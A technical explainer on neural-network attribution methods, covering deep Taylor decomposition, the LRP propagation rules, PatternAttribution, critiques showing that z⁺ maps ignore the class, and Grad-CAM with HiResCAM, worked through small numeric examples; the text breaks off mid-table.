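At (1, 1), the direction is (1, 1), the root is (1/3, 1/3), and the relevances are (4/3, 2/3). Integrated gradients with a zero reference, whose path follows the same line, gives the same relevances. At (0, 3), the z⁺ rule gives (0, 2), so the zero-valued input receives no relevance.

The z⁺ root need not be the nearest root with non-negative inputs. In *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2016) note that finding the nearest such root would require solving an optimisation problem. They instead accept a direction that may not be optimal because it gives a closed formula.

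### Inputs that lower the output

The choice of direction matters most when some weights are negative. The neuron max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) has no bias and outputs 3 at (2, 1). Stepping back in five directions gives five roots:

| Rule | Direction | Root | Relevances |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | (2, −1) | (0.8, 1.6) | (2.4, 0.6) |
| z⁺ | (2, 0) | (0.5, 1) | (3, 0) |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | (4, 1) | (0.29, 0.57) | (3.43, −0.43) |
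| LRP-0 | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | (4, −1) |
| zᴮ, range 0 to 3 | (2, −2) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |

Every row adds up to 3 and has no remainder, but the relevance of x₂ ranges from −1 to 1. The differences come entirely from the choice of root, the point the neuron's input is compared with. In the LRP-0 row, the root has a lower x₂ than the input, so x₂ counts against the output. The z⁺ root has the same x₂ as the input, so x₂ gets no relevance. In the w² and zᴮ rows, the root has a higher x₂, so the input's lower x₂ counts in favour of the output.

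The gamma rule comes from *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Montavon, Binder and colleagues, 2019). It multiplies the positive weights by 1 + γ before splitting the relevance:

Rᵢ = aᵢ(wᵢ + γwᵢ⁺) / Σ a(w + γw⁺) · R

LRP-γ lengthens the step toward the reference point along inputs with positive weights. Setting γ = 0 gives LRP-0, and as γ grows the rule approaches the z⁺ rule. The user can thus choose how much negative relevance to propagate.

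The zᴮ rule is for pixels, whose values range from l to h. It searches for a root between the input and the image that would suppress the neuron most, which has the value l wherever the weight is positive and h wherever it is negative. The rule requires l ≤ 0 ≤ h, which guarantees that this root exists. A black pixel of value zero can have positive relevance if the neuron responds to darkness there, whereas gradient × input always gives such a pixel zero relevance.

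Bach and colleagues had already proposed separating positive from negative contributions, in what later papers call the αβ rule. The rule distributes α times the relevance over the positive contributions and subtracts β times the relevance, distributed over the negative ones, with α − β = 1. Choosing α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z⁺ rule. According to *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Samek, Arras and colleagues, this is the only version that fits into deep Taylor decomposition. With α = 2 and β = 1, the neuron in the table would get relevances of (6, −3). These correspond to the root (−1, −2), which no ReLU layer can produce.

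### Relevance in the deeper layers

So far the quantity to explain has been the neuron's own output, which is correct for the output neuron because its relevance equals its score. A hidden neuron's relevance also depends on all the layers above it, which in turn depend on the activations below it. The function to explain is therefore much more complicated than one ReLU.

Montavon and colleagues replace it with a simpler function, which they call a relevance model. Their training-free model assumes that a neuron's relevance is its activation times a constant:

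Rⱼ = aⱼ · cⱼ

Multiplying a ReLU neuron by a positive constant doesn't move its roots, so all the rules above still apply.

The argument for this assumption proceeds by induction from the output, where c = 1. If the neurons in one layer have this form and the z⁺ rule sends their relevance down, a neuron i in the layer below receives aᵢ times

cᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ⁺Rⱼ / (Σ aw⁺ for neuron j)

This factor depends on aᵢ only through sums over many other neurons, which weaken the effect of aᵢ, so Montavon and colleagues conclude that the factor is approximately constant.

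The accuracy of treating c as constant depends on the neurons above. If the output neuron is max(0, 2h₁ + h₂ − 1) and both hidden activations are 2, the z⁺ rule gives h₁ a relevance of 3.33, so c is 3.33/2 = 1.67. Raising h₁ by 10% raises c by only about 1%. If the output neuron is instead max(0, h₁ − h₂), with activations of 2 and 1, the same rise in h₁ raises c by 9%, from 0.500 to 0.545. The approximation is worst where contributions nearly cancel. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* questions whether the resulting reference points are valid.

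Montavon and colleagues also tried a min-max relevance model, which does not hold c constant. A small ReLU network learns to predict each neuron's relevance from the activations below it. The network has a negative bias that depends on the relevances in higher layers, which keeps it from responding to features that those layers did not use. The map then conserves relevance only up to the prediction error, and the method requires training the extra network.

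### LRP-0 and gradient × input

LRP-0 is the basic rule from the start of this section, applied at every layer. In a ReLU network it gives the same map as gradient × input. To see why, write the relevances as aⱼcⱼ again. The basic rule then becomes

cᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · (max(0, zⱼ) / zⱼ) · cⱼ

The fraction is 1 if neuron j is active and 0 if it is off. Backpropagation computes gradients in a ReLU network the same way, so cᵢ is the derivative of the score with respect to aᵢ, and the relevance of an input is xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ. In the two-layer example above, the gradient and the relevances at (1, 1) are both (1, 5).

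Samek and colleagues state the result for networks without biases. The equality also holds with biases if zⱼ in the denominator includes them, but the relevances then no longer add up to the score. If the denominator omits the biases, the fraction is no longer 1 for an active neuron, so the two maps agree only in networks without biases.

The biases also determine whether the reference point of LRP-0, which is zero at every neuron, is a root. With a negative bias, as in max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1), zero lies beyond the root. With a positive bias, the neuron is still active at zero. The neuron's active side reaches its root exactly at zero only when there is no bias. The z-rule in the 2015 deep Taylor paper also steps back towards zero but stops at the root. Its formula differs from that of LRP-0 only in omitting the bias from the denominator. For max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1), the z-rule gives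 (4/3, 2/3), while LRP-0 gives (2, 1).

Since LRP-0 is gradient × input, it is also as unstable. Montavon and colleagues demonstrate this with max(x₁, x₂), computed as half the sum of three ReLUs whose inputs are x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁ and x₁ + x₂. Two nearly identical inputs then give these maps:

| Input | Output | LRP-0 | z⁺ rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1.9) | 2 | (2, 0) | (1.05, 0.95) |
| (1.9, 2) | 2 | (0, 2) | (0.95, 1.05) |

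The z⁺ map barely changes while the LRP-0 map flips, but this stability has a drawback. In the first row, the z⁺ rule attributes almost half of the output to x₂, even though a small change in x₂ would not affect the output.

The epsilon rule is a milder correction to LRP-0. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, LRP-0 divides by a number close to zero. For example, a neuron with contributions of 5 and −4.9 and a relevance of 1 passes down relevances of 50 and −49. Bach and colleagues add a small constant ε to the denominator, or subtract it if the denominator is negative. With ε = 0.1, the neuron passes down 25 and −24.5, and half of its relevance is lost.

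The epsilon rule moves the Taylor reference point from zero to a fraction δ = ε/(aⱼ + ε) of the neuron's input. With ε = 0.1, the reference is at about 1% of the input for a neuron with an activation of 10, and at 50% for one with an activation of 0.1. The rule therefore reduces the relevance passed back through weakly active neurons and barely changes it for strongly active ones. In a network without biases, the reference is not a root, and the relevance lost is the part of the neuron's output that remains at the reference.

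In practice, users combine several rules in one network. Samek and colleagues recommend LRP-0 only for simple functions such as the very top layers, because its reference point is far from the data. They suggest the epsilon rule for fully connected layers, gamma or z⁺ for convolutional layers, and zᴮ for the pixels. Transformers need further rules for attention and normalisation. Any combination of rules takes only one backward pass. In a speed test by Samek and colleagues, LRP explained 204 images per second on VGG-16, compared with 5.8 for integrated gradients with 25 evaluations per image.

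### Learning the direction from data

All of these directions come from the weights, the activations or the range of the inputs. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) introduces PatternAttribution, which learns the direction from data instead. It assumes that each input to a neuron is the sum of a signal, which varies with the quantity the neuron extracts, and a distractor, which does not. The weights have to cancel the distractor, so they may be of little help in locating the signal.

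In their example, the input is x = y·(1, 0) + d·(1, 1), where y is the quantity to extract and d is random. A linear model trained to recover y learns the weights (1, −1), which cancel the distractor d·(1, 1). If y = 1 and d = 3, the input is (4, 3) and the output is 1.

| Rule | Root | Relevances |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | (4, −3) |
| w² | (3.5, 3.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| PatternAttribution | (3, 3) | (1, 0) |

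Only the last row matches how the data were generated, with the whole signal in x₁. Its root is the distractor. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a root should be the distractor, and that choosing a root always amounts to guessing it. LRP-0 implicitly assumes no distractor, so the values 3 and −3 that cancel in the forward pass reappear in the map as noise.

The z⁺ rule also gives the root (3, 3) here, because only the input with the positive weight carries signal. If the signal direction were (2, 1) instead, the ideal weights would still be (1, −1) and the z⁺ rule would still give (1, 0), but PatternAttribution would give (2, −1).

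To find the signal's direction, the method uses the covariance between the neuron's inputs and its output. For a linear neuron, the direction is

v = cov(x, y) / var(y)

In the example, x₂ contains only the distractor, which is unrelated to y, so the covariance of x₂ with y is zero and v = (1, 0). For ReLU neurons, the averages cover only inputs that activate the neuron. *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (2020) describes the implementation of the backward pass as ordinary backpropagation, except that each weight is multiplied by its entry in v. This scales down weights that mainly cancel the distractor.

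Kindermans and colleagues judged a direction by how well the best linear function of the supposed distractor could predict the neuron's output. A good prediction means that the distractor still contains some of the signal. For the neurons of VGG-16, the learned directions left less information about the output in the distractor than the weights did. This suggests that real networks contain distractors to cancel, but the comparison favours the learned directions because the method optimises the same criterion to find them. Unlike the z⁺ rule, the formula does not guarantee that the root stays within the range of possible activations.

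### The MNIST and ImageNet experiments

Montavon and colleagues first tested deep Taylor decomposition on images of two handwritten MNIST digits side by side. The network had to output 100 if one of the digits was between 0 and 3, and 0 otherwise. The other digit, between 4 and 9, was a distractor. The network had one layer of 400 ReLUs, and training kept all its biases at or below zero.

They compared two deep Taylor rules with squared gradients and with a single expansion of the whole network. For the single expansion, they looked for the nearest image at which the output fell below 10% of its original value.

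| Method | Adds up to the output | Appearance of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradients | No | Uneven, with relevance at the empty image border |
| One expansion of the whole network | No, much is lost | Selective but incomplete |
| w² rule | Yes | Blurred and slightly misaligned |
| zᴮ rule | Yes | Blurred but complete and well aligned |

All four methods placed most of the relevance on the correct digit. The middle column follows from the mathematics, so for the deep Taylor rules it confirms the derivation but doesn't show that the maps are faithful to the network. A deeper network with two such layers gave a more informative result. Its squared-gradient and single-expansion maps became noisy, while its deep Taylor maps looked much as before. The training-free model and the trained min-max model gave maps of similar quality, which supports treating c as a constant, at least for a network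 this small.

Searching for a root of the whole network required too much computation for ImageNet photographs, so Montavon and colleagues used only the training-free model and compared its maps with gradient maps. They applied the zᴮ rule to the first layer and the z⁺ rule to all others in two existing networks, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet. The relevance maps covered whole objects, while the gradient maps highlighted a few pixels. The relevance maps highlighted a shark's dorsal fin, the flame above some matchsticks and both frogs in a picture of two, and gave little relevance to the grass behind a motorcycle. In photographs of a scooter in a busy street and sheep against a background of their own colour, much of the relevance went to the background.

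These results are based on visual inspection of a handful of photographs. A viewer cannot tell whether a map covers the object because the network uses all of it or because the z⁺ rule spreads relevance widely.

A supplement compares the deep Taylor maps with those from the older LRP rules, whose best settings varied between networks. With α = 2 and β = 1, the αβ rule worked well on CaffeNet, but its maps were too sparse on GoogLeNet and contained a lot of negative relevance on the digits. The deep Taylor rules gave similar-looking maps in every case without tuning. However, the older rules produced sharper maps and assigned less relevance to irrelevant parts of the image. Montavon and colleagues left explaining this difference to future work.

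## Whether the layer-wise reference points are valid

Deep Taylor decomposition justifies the LRP rules only if a first-order expansion of each neuron's relevance around the root it uses is accurate. Leon Sixt and Tim Landgraf examine this condition in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* and prove that the theory confines the roots to a small region but gives almost no guidance on which point in that region to choose. A separate criticism is that several LRP rules produce nearly the same map whichever class they explain.

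### Roots outside the linear region

The theory requires every root to lie in the input's linear region, where the first-order formula has no remainder. This is easy to ensure for a single ReLU neuron but harder for a hidden neuron's relevance, because the layers above make that relevance depend on the other neurons in the same layer as well.

The following network shows how this can go wrong:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
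h₂ = max(0, x₁ − 0.5)
f = max(0, h₁ − h₂)

At (1, 1), the hidden neurons h₁ and h₂ output 2 and 0.5, so the score is 1.5. The z⁺ rule assigns all of this to h₁ because h₂ has a negative weight. It then uses the root of h₁ at (0, 0) as the reference point and assigns 0.75 to each input. Between (1, 1) and (0, 0), h₂ switches off at x₁ = 0.5, so the root lies in a different linear region of the network.

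Near the input, f equals x₂ + 0.5, because x₁ raises both hidden neurons equally and its effects cancel out. The relevance of h₁ therefore doesn't depend on x₁ there, yet x₁ receives half of it. Some credit for x₁ is reasonable, since setting it to zero would lower the score by 0.5, but a first-order expansion within the input's region would give it none.

Expanding one layer at a time does not enlarge the set of valid roots. Sixt and Landgraf prove this by induction from the output, where the relevance is the score and so has the same linear regions. Each step down adds a layer to the function, and a valid root must stay within the borders created by that layer and the layers above it. The valid roots at any layer therefore lie within the linear region of the network from that layer to the output. These regions can be tiny, because in the worst case their number grows exponentially with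 depth.

Sixt and Landgraf also reject an argument for non-positive biases, which Montavon and colleagues recommended in 2015. They say the main motivation was to guarantee that the origin is a root. As a counterexample, they set every bias in a ReLU layer to −1. The output at zero is then zero, but so is the gradient, because every neuron is off. An expansion at zero would therefore give a blank map for every input. The z⁺ and w² roots of a single neuron avoid this problem because they lie on the border of its active region, where deep Taylor decomposition takes the gradient from the active side.

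### How often the rules pick an invalid root

The propagation rules contain no step that keeps a root inside the correct region. To see how often the roots fall outside it, Sixt and Landgraf built a network with ten inputs, three ReLU layers of ten neurons each, random weights and non-positive biases. They drew 1,000 random inputs for which the output exceeded 0.1 and explicitly computed the roots for LRP-0, the w² rule, the z⁺ rule and the gamma rule with γ = 1.

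One test of validity compared the network's gradient at each root with its gradient at the input. Two points in the same linear region must have equal gradients, but points in different regions can have equal gradients too, so the test can only overstate the share of valid roots. All four rules fell short of the 100% that the theory requires. With the gamma rule, only 38.70% of the roots passed.

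A second check tested whether moving to the root changed the network's output. With the gamma rule, 13.85% of the roots left the output exactly the same. Sixt and Landgraf expected 0% and point out that such a root cannot explain the output.

They did not train the network, arguing that a single counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They expect larger networks to do worse because these have more linear regions. The experiment shows that the rules can violate the theory's assumption, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in a trained image classifier or how much it distorts the maps.

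Checking conservation does not reveal the violation, because the shares in each rule add up to 1 wherever the root lies.

### Fixed roots and moving roots

If we could restrict every root to the correct region, the result would depend on how the roots move when the input changes slightly.

Deep Taylor decomposition passes relevance down from a hidden layer by differentiating that layer's relevance, which is a gradient times a displacement a − ã, where ã is the root. The product rule gives two terms. One contains the derivative of the gradient, which is zero within a linear region. The other contains the derivative of the displacement, which is 1 minus the derivative of ã with respect to a.

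If the roots stay fixed, that factor is 1. The derivatives of successive layers then multiply just as they do in backpropagation, and the first-order terms at the input are

∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x̃)

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. With x̃ = 0 this is gradient × input, so the layer-by-layer procedure has added nothing. Sixt and Landgraf argue that fixed roots would be a sensible choice, since one would have to search for a root only once per linear region. But the map would then inherit the gradient's instability, which deep Taylor decomposition was supposed to avoid.

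Reference points that move with the activations can change the saliency map without changing the relevances in the layer above. In the example below, f = h₁ + h₂, with hidden neurons hᵢ = max(0, xᵢ), and the input is (1, 1). Both hidden reference points are 0.5 and both input reference points are 0.9. The rows differ only in how fast the hidden reference points move when the hidden activations change.

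| Rates of movement | Relevance of h₁ and h₂ | Relevance of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.1) |
| 3 and −3 | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.2, 0.4) |
| −3 and 3 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.4, −0.2) |

All of these points lie in the input's linear region. Since the theory does not restrict the rates, Sixt and Landgraf conclude that it could justify any explanation.

The score is not zero at these reference points, so one could object that they are not true roots. Requiring a zero narrows the choice of reference point but doesn't determine it. For the neuron max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) at (2, 1), every point with x₂ = 2x₁ is a root. The root (5, 10) has non-negative inputs and lies on the border of the neuron's active region, but it gives relevances of −6 and 9, whereas LRP-0 gives 4 and −1. Both pairs add up to the output of 3. Sixt and Landgraf note that no set of axioms singles out a deep Taylor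 map in the way that four axioms uniquely determine Shapley values.

This result means that Taylor's theorem can't be used to justify the z⁺ rule over other formulas, but it doesn't change how the rules behave. The z⁺ rule is a fixed formula, so applying it still gives one definite map. The training-free relevance model also never computes how the roots move, since it treats the factor c as a constant.

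Replacing ReLU with a smooth function such as softplus would remove the borders between regions, but the second derivative would no longer be zero. Each layer would then add a higher derivative, so a network with n layers would involve derivatives of order n. Sixt and Landgraf say it is unclear how these chains of derivatives behave.

### Why some maps ignore the class

Researchers found the problem with the maps before the problem with the theory. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) showed that for many propagation rules, the final layers of a network, which determine the predicted class, have almost no influence on the map.

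The z⁺ rule passes back only non-negative shares of relevance, so each backward step multiplies the relevances by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one. A rank-one matrix turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. The choice of class only sets the starting vector, so in the limit it can change the map's scale or sign but not its pattern. Normalising the map for display removes the scale.

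The effect appears in a network with two neurons per layer, where each neuron sends 60% of its relevance to one neuron below and 40% to the other. Class A starts with relevances (1, 0) and class B with (0, 1). The last two columns show the same calculation for a rule that allows negative shares, here 200% and −100%.

| Layers passed | Class A, 60% and 40% | Class B, 60% and 40% | Class A, 200% and −100% | Class B, 200% and −100% |
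|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | (2, −1) | (−1, 2) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | (5, −4) | (−4, 5) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) | (14, −13) | (−13, 14) |

Every row conserves relevance. Positive shares average the two classes together. Negative shares keep the classes separate, but the values grow. Sixt and colleagues found the same trade-off in the αβ rule, which avoided convergence only when α and β were large, and its maps were then rather noisy.

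In convolutional layers, each neuron connects only to a small patch of the image, so the averaging is more local and takes more layers. Sixt and colleagues therefore tested whether real networks are deep enough for the averaging to matter. They used VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, with 200 validation images for each.

They first compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using a similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. The index was very close to 1 for the converging rules and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other methods. When VGG-16 was given a photograph containing both a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, the z⁺ maps for the two classes looked the same.

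Sixt and colleagues next repeated the weight randomisation of Adebayo and colleagues, again starting from the last layer. The z⁺ maps stayed almost the same even after the randomisation reached the convolutional layers. Randomising the last layer sometimes flipped a map's sign, so Sixt and colleagues also compared each map with its inverse and kept the higher similarity.

For the third test, they left the network unchanged and replaced the relevances at one layer with two random vectors. They then propagated both down and measured the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for all the modified backpropagation rules except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT. The αβ rule with its usual setting of α = 2 and β = 1 converged too, despite its negative shares. PatternAttribution also converged, though more slowly, and the evidence for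 this is mainly experimental because the proof does not cover it.

DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each influence the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too, which supports their view that negative relevance is what preserves information about the class.

These results affect maps that people use, but how much they matter depends on what the map is meant to explain. Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the problem because the standard image datasets mostly show one object per picture. They also mention brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where local features may be enough because the scan contains no evidence for a competing class. A map that does not depend on the class is much less useful for explaining why a network classified a picture as "cat" rather than "dog" when both animals are in it.

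### Mixing rules by layer

A common remedy, LRP-Composite, uses LRP-0 in the fully connected layers at the top and the z⁺ or αβ rule in the convolutional layers below. LRP-0 does not converge, so the relevances that reach the convolutional layers still depend on the class. On VGG-16, the resulting maps change with the class and when the weights are randomised.

The improvement is coarse, however. If the last convolutional layer has 8 by 8 locations, the upper layers can brighten or darken each cell of a matching grid, but the rules in the lower layers largely fix the pattern inside each cell. Sixt and colleagues found that the randomised maps for VGG-16 differed mainly in this local scaling. The map can show that the cat's side of the picture matters for "cat", but it is weak evidence about which details of the cat the later convolutional layers use.

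ResNet-50 benefits less from the mixed rules. It averages each feature over all locations before its only fully connected layer, so LRP-0 passes the same gradient vector to every location. Its last convolutional layers also work on a 7 by 7 grid, where a few 3 by 3 filters are enough to combine information from the whole image. Sixt and colleagues found that the mixed rules did not prevent convergence in ResNet-50.

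Contrastive LRP subtracts a map for all the other classes from the map for the chosen class. This makes the small remaining difference between the maps visible, but the convolutional layers still average out most of the information about the class.

### A benchmark with known answers

The strongest evidence for the z⁺ rule comes from *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), in which Arras, Osman and Samek tested attribution methods on questions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects. They knew which objects each question depended on, so they could check whether each method assigned relevance to those objects. LRP, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were the most accurate methods, and Grad-CAM and Deconvnet the least.

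The z⁺ rule did particularly well, which seems to contradict the finding that its maps ignore the upper layers. Arras and colleagues suggested that the convergence might dominate only in very deep networks. But the median cosine similarity for the z⁺ rule was above 0.999999 in the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, which counts against this explanation.

Sixt and Landgraf repeated the setup to find out what the maps depend on. They trained a relation network to 93.47% accuracy, close to the 93.3% that Arras and colleagues reported for the same type of network. They then computed 1,000 z⁺ maps for the correct answer and compared them with maps for a wrong answer of the same kind, such as another shape, and with maps for a different question.

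Changing the answer made no visible difference to the maps, but changing the question moved the relevance to other objects. The number of pixels that changed by nearly the full range was about ten times higher when the question changed than when the answer did.

The network's architecture explains the difference. A relation network takes the 64 locations in its last convolutional layer, forms all 4,096 pairs, and attaches an encoding of the question to each pair. Training adapts the image features and the question encoding to each other, so the neurons in the layer just above respond more strongly to locations that match the question. The z⁺ map picks up these activations even though it loses the information about the answer.

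Both findings can therefore be correct. The z⁺ map shows which object the question is about, but it would look the same if someone altered the network to answer "sphere" instead of "cube". Results for guided backpropagation support this reading. It was among the most accurate methods on the benchmark, but its maps don't change when the last layer of VGG-16 is randomised. Finding the right object is useful, but it doesn't show that a map explains the answer.

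### What randomisation tests can establish

Randomisation tests have also been criticised, notably in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). Even a useless map can pass them. For example, a map of pure noise generated from a seed that depends on the weights would change completely after every randomisation.

Another weakness of these tests is that even a faithful map of the randomised network would resemble the original to some extent. Randomising the top of a network leaves the activations below unchanged, and strongly active neurons will usually still contribute more to the output. For example, if two neurons have activations of 10 and 0.1 and feed into an output with random, normally distributed weights, the first contributes more than the second in 99.4% of cases. The similarity index should fall, but nobody can say in advance how far, so these tests are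 a poor way to rank methods whose maps all change noticeably.

The case against the z⁺ rule holds despite these weaknesses. Comparing the maps for two classes and the cosine test both leave the network's weights unchanged, and both show the same insensitivity, which the proof explains.

A map can ignore the upper layers and still mark areas that affect the output. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) attributes both properties to the way these rules all filter out negative values during the backward pass. It holds that the maps are easy to read and reliable when tested by occlusion, which measures how the output changes when part of the image is covered, but insensitive to randomised weights. On this account, a z⁺ map may be a reasonable guide to where the evidence is, even though its Taylor derivation fails and it can't show which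 class the evidence favours.

Recent work still uses the Taylor framework but relies less on the claim that it identifies the correct root. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) lists the choice of root and the treatment of biases as the two main design choices. For language models, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) recommends computing the basic rule for linear layers as gradient × input, because this avoids dividing by small numbers and needs no ε. That rule avoids the rank-one problem and can be justified without a Taylor expansion at each neuron, but its implied reference point is again zero.

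## Grad-CAM as an expansion in feature maps

Grad-CAM works much like gradient × input, but on the activations of one hidden layer instead of the pixels. Its implied reference point is zero activation in that layer.

The hidden layer is convolutional, which means it slides a set of small filters over the image. Each filter produces a feature map, or channel, which is a grid of activations that are high wherever the filter's pattern appears. Filters respond to edges in early layers and to parts of objects in later ones. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer because its features are the most specific to objects but still have a position in the image. In many networks, the fully connected layers that follow lose this position.

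### Computing the map

1. Run the image through the network and record the feature maps A₁, …, A_K of the chosen layer.
2. Backpropagate from the class score s to every activation in these maps.
3. Average the gradient over the Z locations of each map, which gives one weight per map.
4. Multiply each map by its weight and add up the results.
5. Apply a ReLU to the sum.
6. Enlarge the result to the size of the image.

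With Aₖ(i, j) for the activation of map k at row i and column j, steps 3 to 5 are

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂s/∂Aₖ(i, j)

map(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i, j))

In VGG-16, the last feature maps have 14 by 14 locations, so each value covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

Selvaraju and colleagues apply the ReLU to show only evidence for the chosen class, since they expect negative values to belong to other classes. Without it, the maps sometimes covered more than the chosen object. The paper describes the positive areas as pixels whose intensity should increase to raise the score. That describes sensitivity, but Grad-CAM also multiplies its gradient-based weights by the activations, so a location with no activation gets zero even if activation there would raise the score.

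Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM's maps by drawing a box around the largest connected area above 15% of each map's maximum. On ImageNet with VGG-16, the predicted class or its box was wrong for 56.5% of images, compared with 61.1% for the gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues.

### A two-map example

Suppose the chosen layer has two feature maps with four locations each. A semicolon separates the rows:

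A₁ = [4, 0; 0, 0]

A₂ = [0, 2; 2, 0]

The rest of the network averages each map and computes the score

s = 3·mean(A₁) − mean(A₂) + 0.5

Both means are 1, so the score is 2.5. Each activation in A₁ makes up a quarter of its mean, so its derivative is 3/4 = 0.75. The derivative for each activation in A₂ is −0.25. Averaging identical numbers changes nothing, so these are also the Grad-CAM weights, and the weighted sum is

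0.75·A₁ − 0.25·A₂ = [3, −0.5; −0.5, 0]

These values add up to 2. With all activations at zero the score would be 0.5, so 2 is exactly the change from the reference point. The ReLU then sets the two negative values to zero, leaving [3, 0; 0, 0], which adds up to 3. The final map therefore lacks completeness, even though the expansion is exact. Users usually rescale the map to run from 0 to 1, so its total is no longer in the units of the score.

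### The Taylor derivation

Deng and colleagues prove that the total Grad-CAM gives each channel, before the ReLU, is a first-order Taylor term. The proof uses the average of each feature map:

Fₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

It assumes that the score depends on the feature maps only through these averages, so that s = h(F₁, …, F_K) for some function h. Taking the gradient at the actual averages and using zero as the reference gives

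h(F) − h(0) ≈ Σₖ Fₖ · ∂h/∂Fₖ

To connect this with Grad-CAM, we need the gradient for a single activation. Raising one activation by 1 raises its map's average by 1/Z, so the chain rule gives

∂s/∂Aₖ(i, j) = (1/Z) · ∂h/∂Fₖ

Adding this up over all Z locations gives ∂h/∂Fₖ on the right. On the left it gives Z·αₖ, because αₖ is the average of the same derivatives. Therefore ∂h/∂Fₖ = Z·αₖ, and the Taylor term for channel k is

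Fₖ · ∂h/∂Fₖ = αₖ · Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

The right-hand side is what channel k adds to the Grad-CAM map in total. In the example, the two channels add 3 and −1.

The assumption holds for networks that average each feature map just before the classifier, such as ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet. If the classifier is a single linear layer, h is linear and there is no remainder. In that case, Grad-CAM gives the same heatmap as its predecessor, class activation mapping (CAM), which weights the feature maps by the classifier's own weights. If h is non-linear, there is a remainder. For example, max(0, 3F₁ − F₂ − 1) rises from 0 at zero to 1 at (1, 1), but the Taylor terms are 3 and −1, which add up to 2.

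In VGG-16, fully connected layers read every location separately, so the score depends on where a feature appears and the proof does not apply.

Deng and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM for coarse saliency maps of convolutional networks. They say it has a small approximation error, assigns the Taylor terms correctly and uses an unbiased baseline. Their reasons support the first two claims but not the third. They object to a black image as the baseline because it favours values far from zero, but Grad-CAM's baseline favours strongly active channels in the same way.

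### Zero activation as a reference point

After a ReLU, an activation of zero means the filter's weighted sum was zero or negative, so its pattern was absent or too weak to activate the filter. This makes zero a more natural reference point for feature maps than for pixels, where it may be just another colour. If a network detects no wheel in a photograph, it is reasonable for the wheel channel to contribute nothing to the score for "car".

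Grad-CAM's reference point sets all channels to zero at once, and there may be no image that does this. Suppose one channel computes max(0, x − 0.2) and another max(0, 0.5 − x), where x is the brightness of a pixel. The first is zero only if x is at most 0.2 and the second only if x is at least 0.5, so at least one is active at any brightness. Lucas, Lerma and colleagues (2022), in *RSI-Grad-CAM*, ask more generally which activations in a hidden layer could represent the absence of a feature, and consider this less clear than for images.

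The classifier can still favor one class when all activations are zero. If a linear layer follows the averaging, the scores at zero are the layer's biases, which can differ between classes. In the two-map example, the score at zero is 0.5. If a second class always has a score of −1.5, the first class has a probability of 0.88 at the reference point.

One alternative is to run a baseline image through the network and use its activations as the reference point. Suppose a black image gives 0.4 everywhere in A₁ and zero everywhere in A₂. Multiplying the gradient by the displacement from these activations gives the map [2.7, −0.8; −0.8, −0.3]. Its entries sum to 0.8 because the black image already has a score of 1.7. The bottom-right location, previously zero, now counts against the class because the black image activates A₁ there and the actual image does not. The baseline could also be an image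 adjusted to give nearly equal class probabilities, like the one Lerma and Lucas computed.

The argument for zero also requires taking the activations after the ReLU. Many networks apply a normalisation layer and a ReLU after the last convolution, whose raw output can be negative. Adding a constant to that output and compensating in the next layer would move the reference point, just as shifting the pixels does for gradient × input.

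### Keeping the gradient at each location

Grad-CAM gives every location in a feature map the same weight. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, show that this can highlight places that contribute nothing to the score. Their method, HiResCAM, leaves out the averaging:

map(i, j) = Σₖ Aₖ(i, j) · ∂s/∂Aₖ(i, j)

This expansion is gradient × input with the feature maps as the input. For networks that average each map and then apply one linear layer, it gives the same picture as Grad-CAM, because the gradient is already the same at every location within a map.

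A difference appears when the classifier weights each location in the example's two feature maps separately, with weights [0, 1; 1, 1] for A₁ and [−3, 2; 0, 0] for A₂. The only active location in A₁ has a weight of 0. In A₂, the top-right activation of 2 has a weight of 2, and the bottom-left activation has a weight of 0. With a bias of 0.5, the score is 4.5, 4 more than when all activations are zero.

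| Method | Weight of A₁ | Weight of A₂ | Map before ReLU | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | −0.25 | [3, −0.5; −0.5, 0] | 2 |
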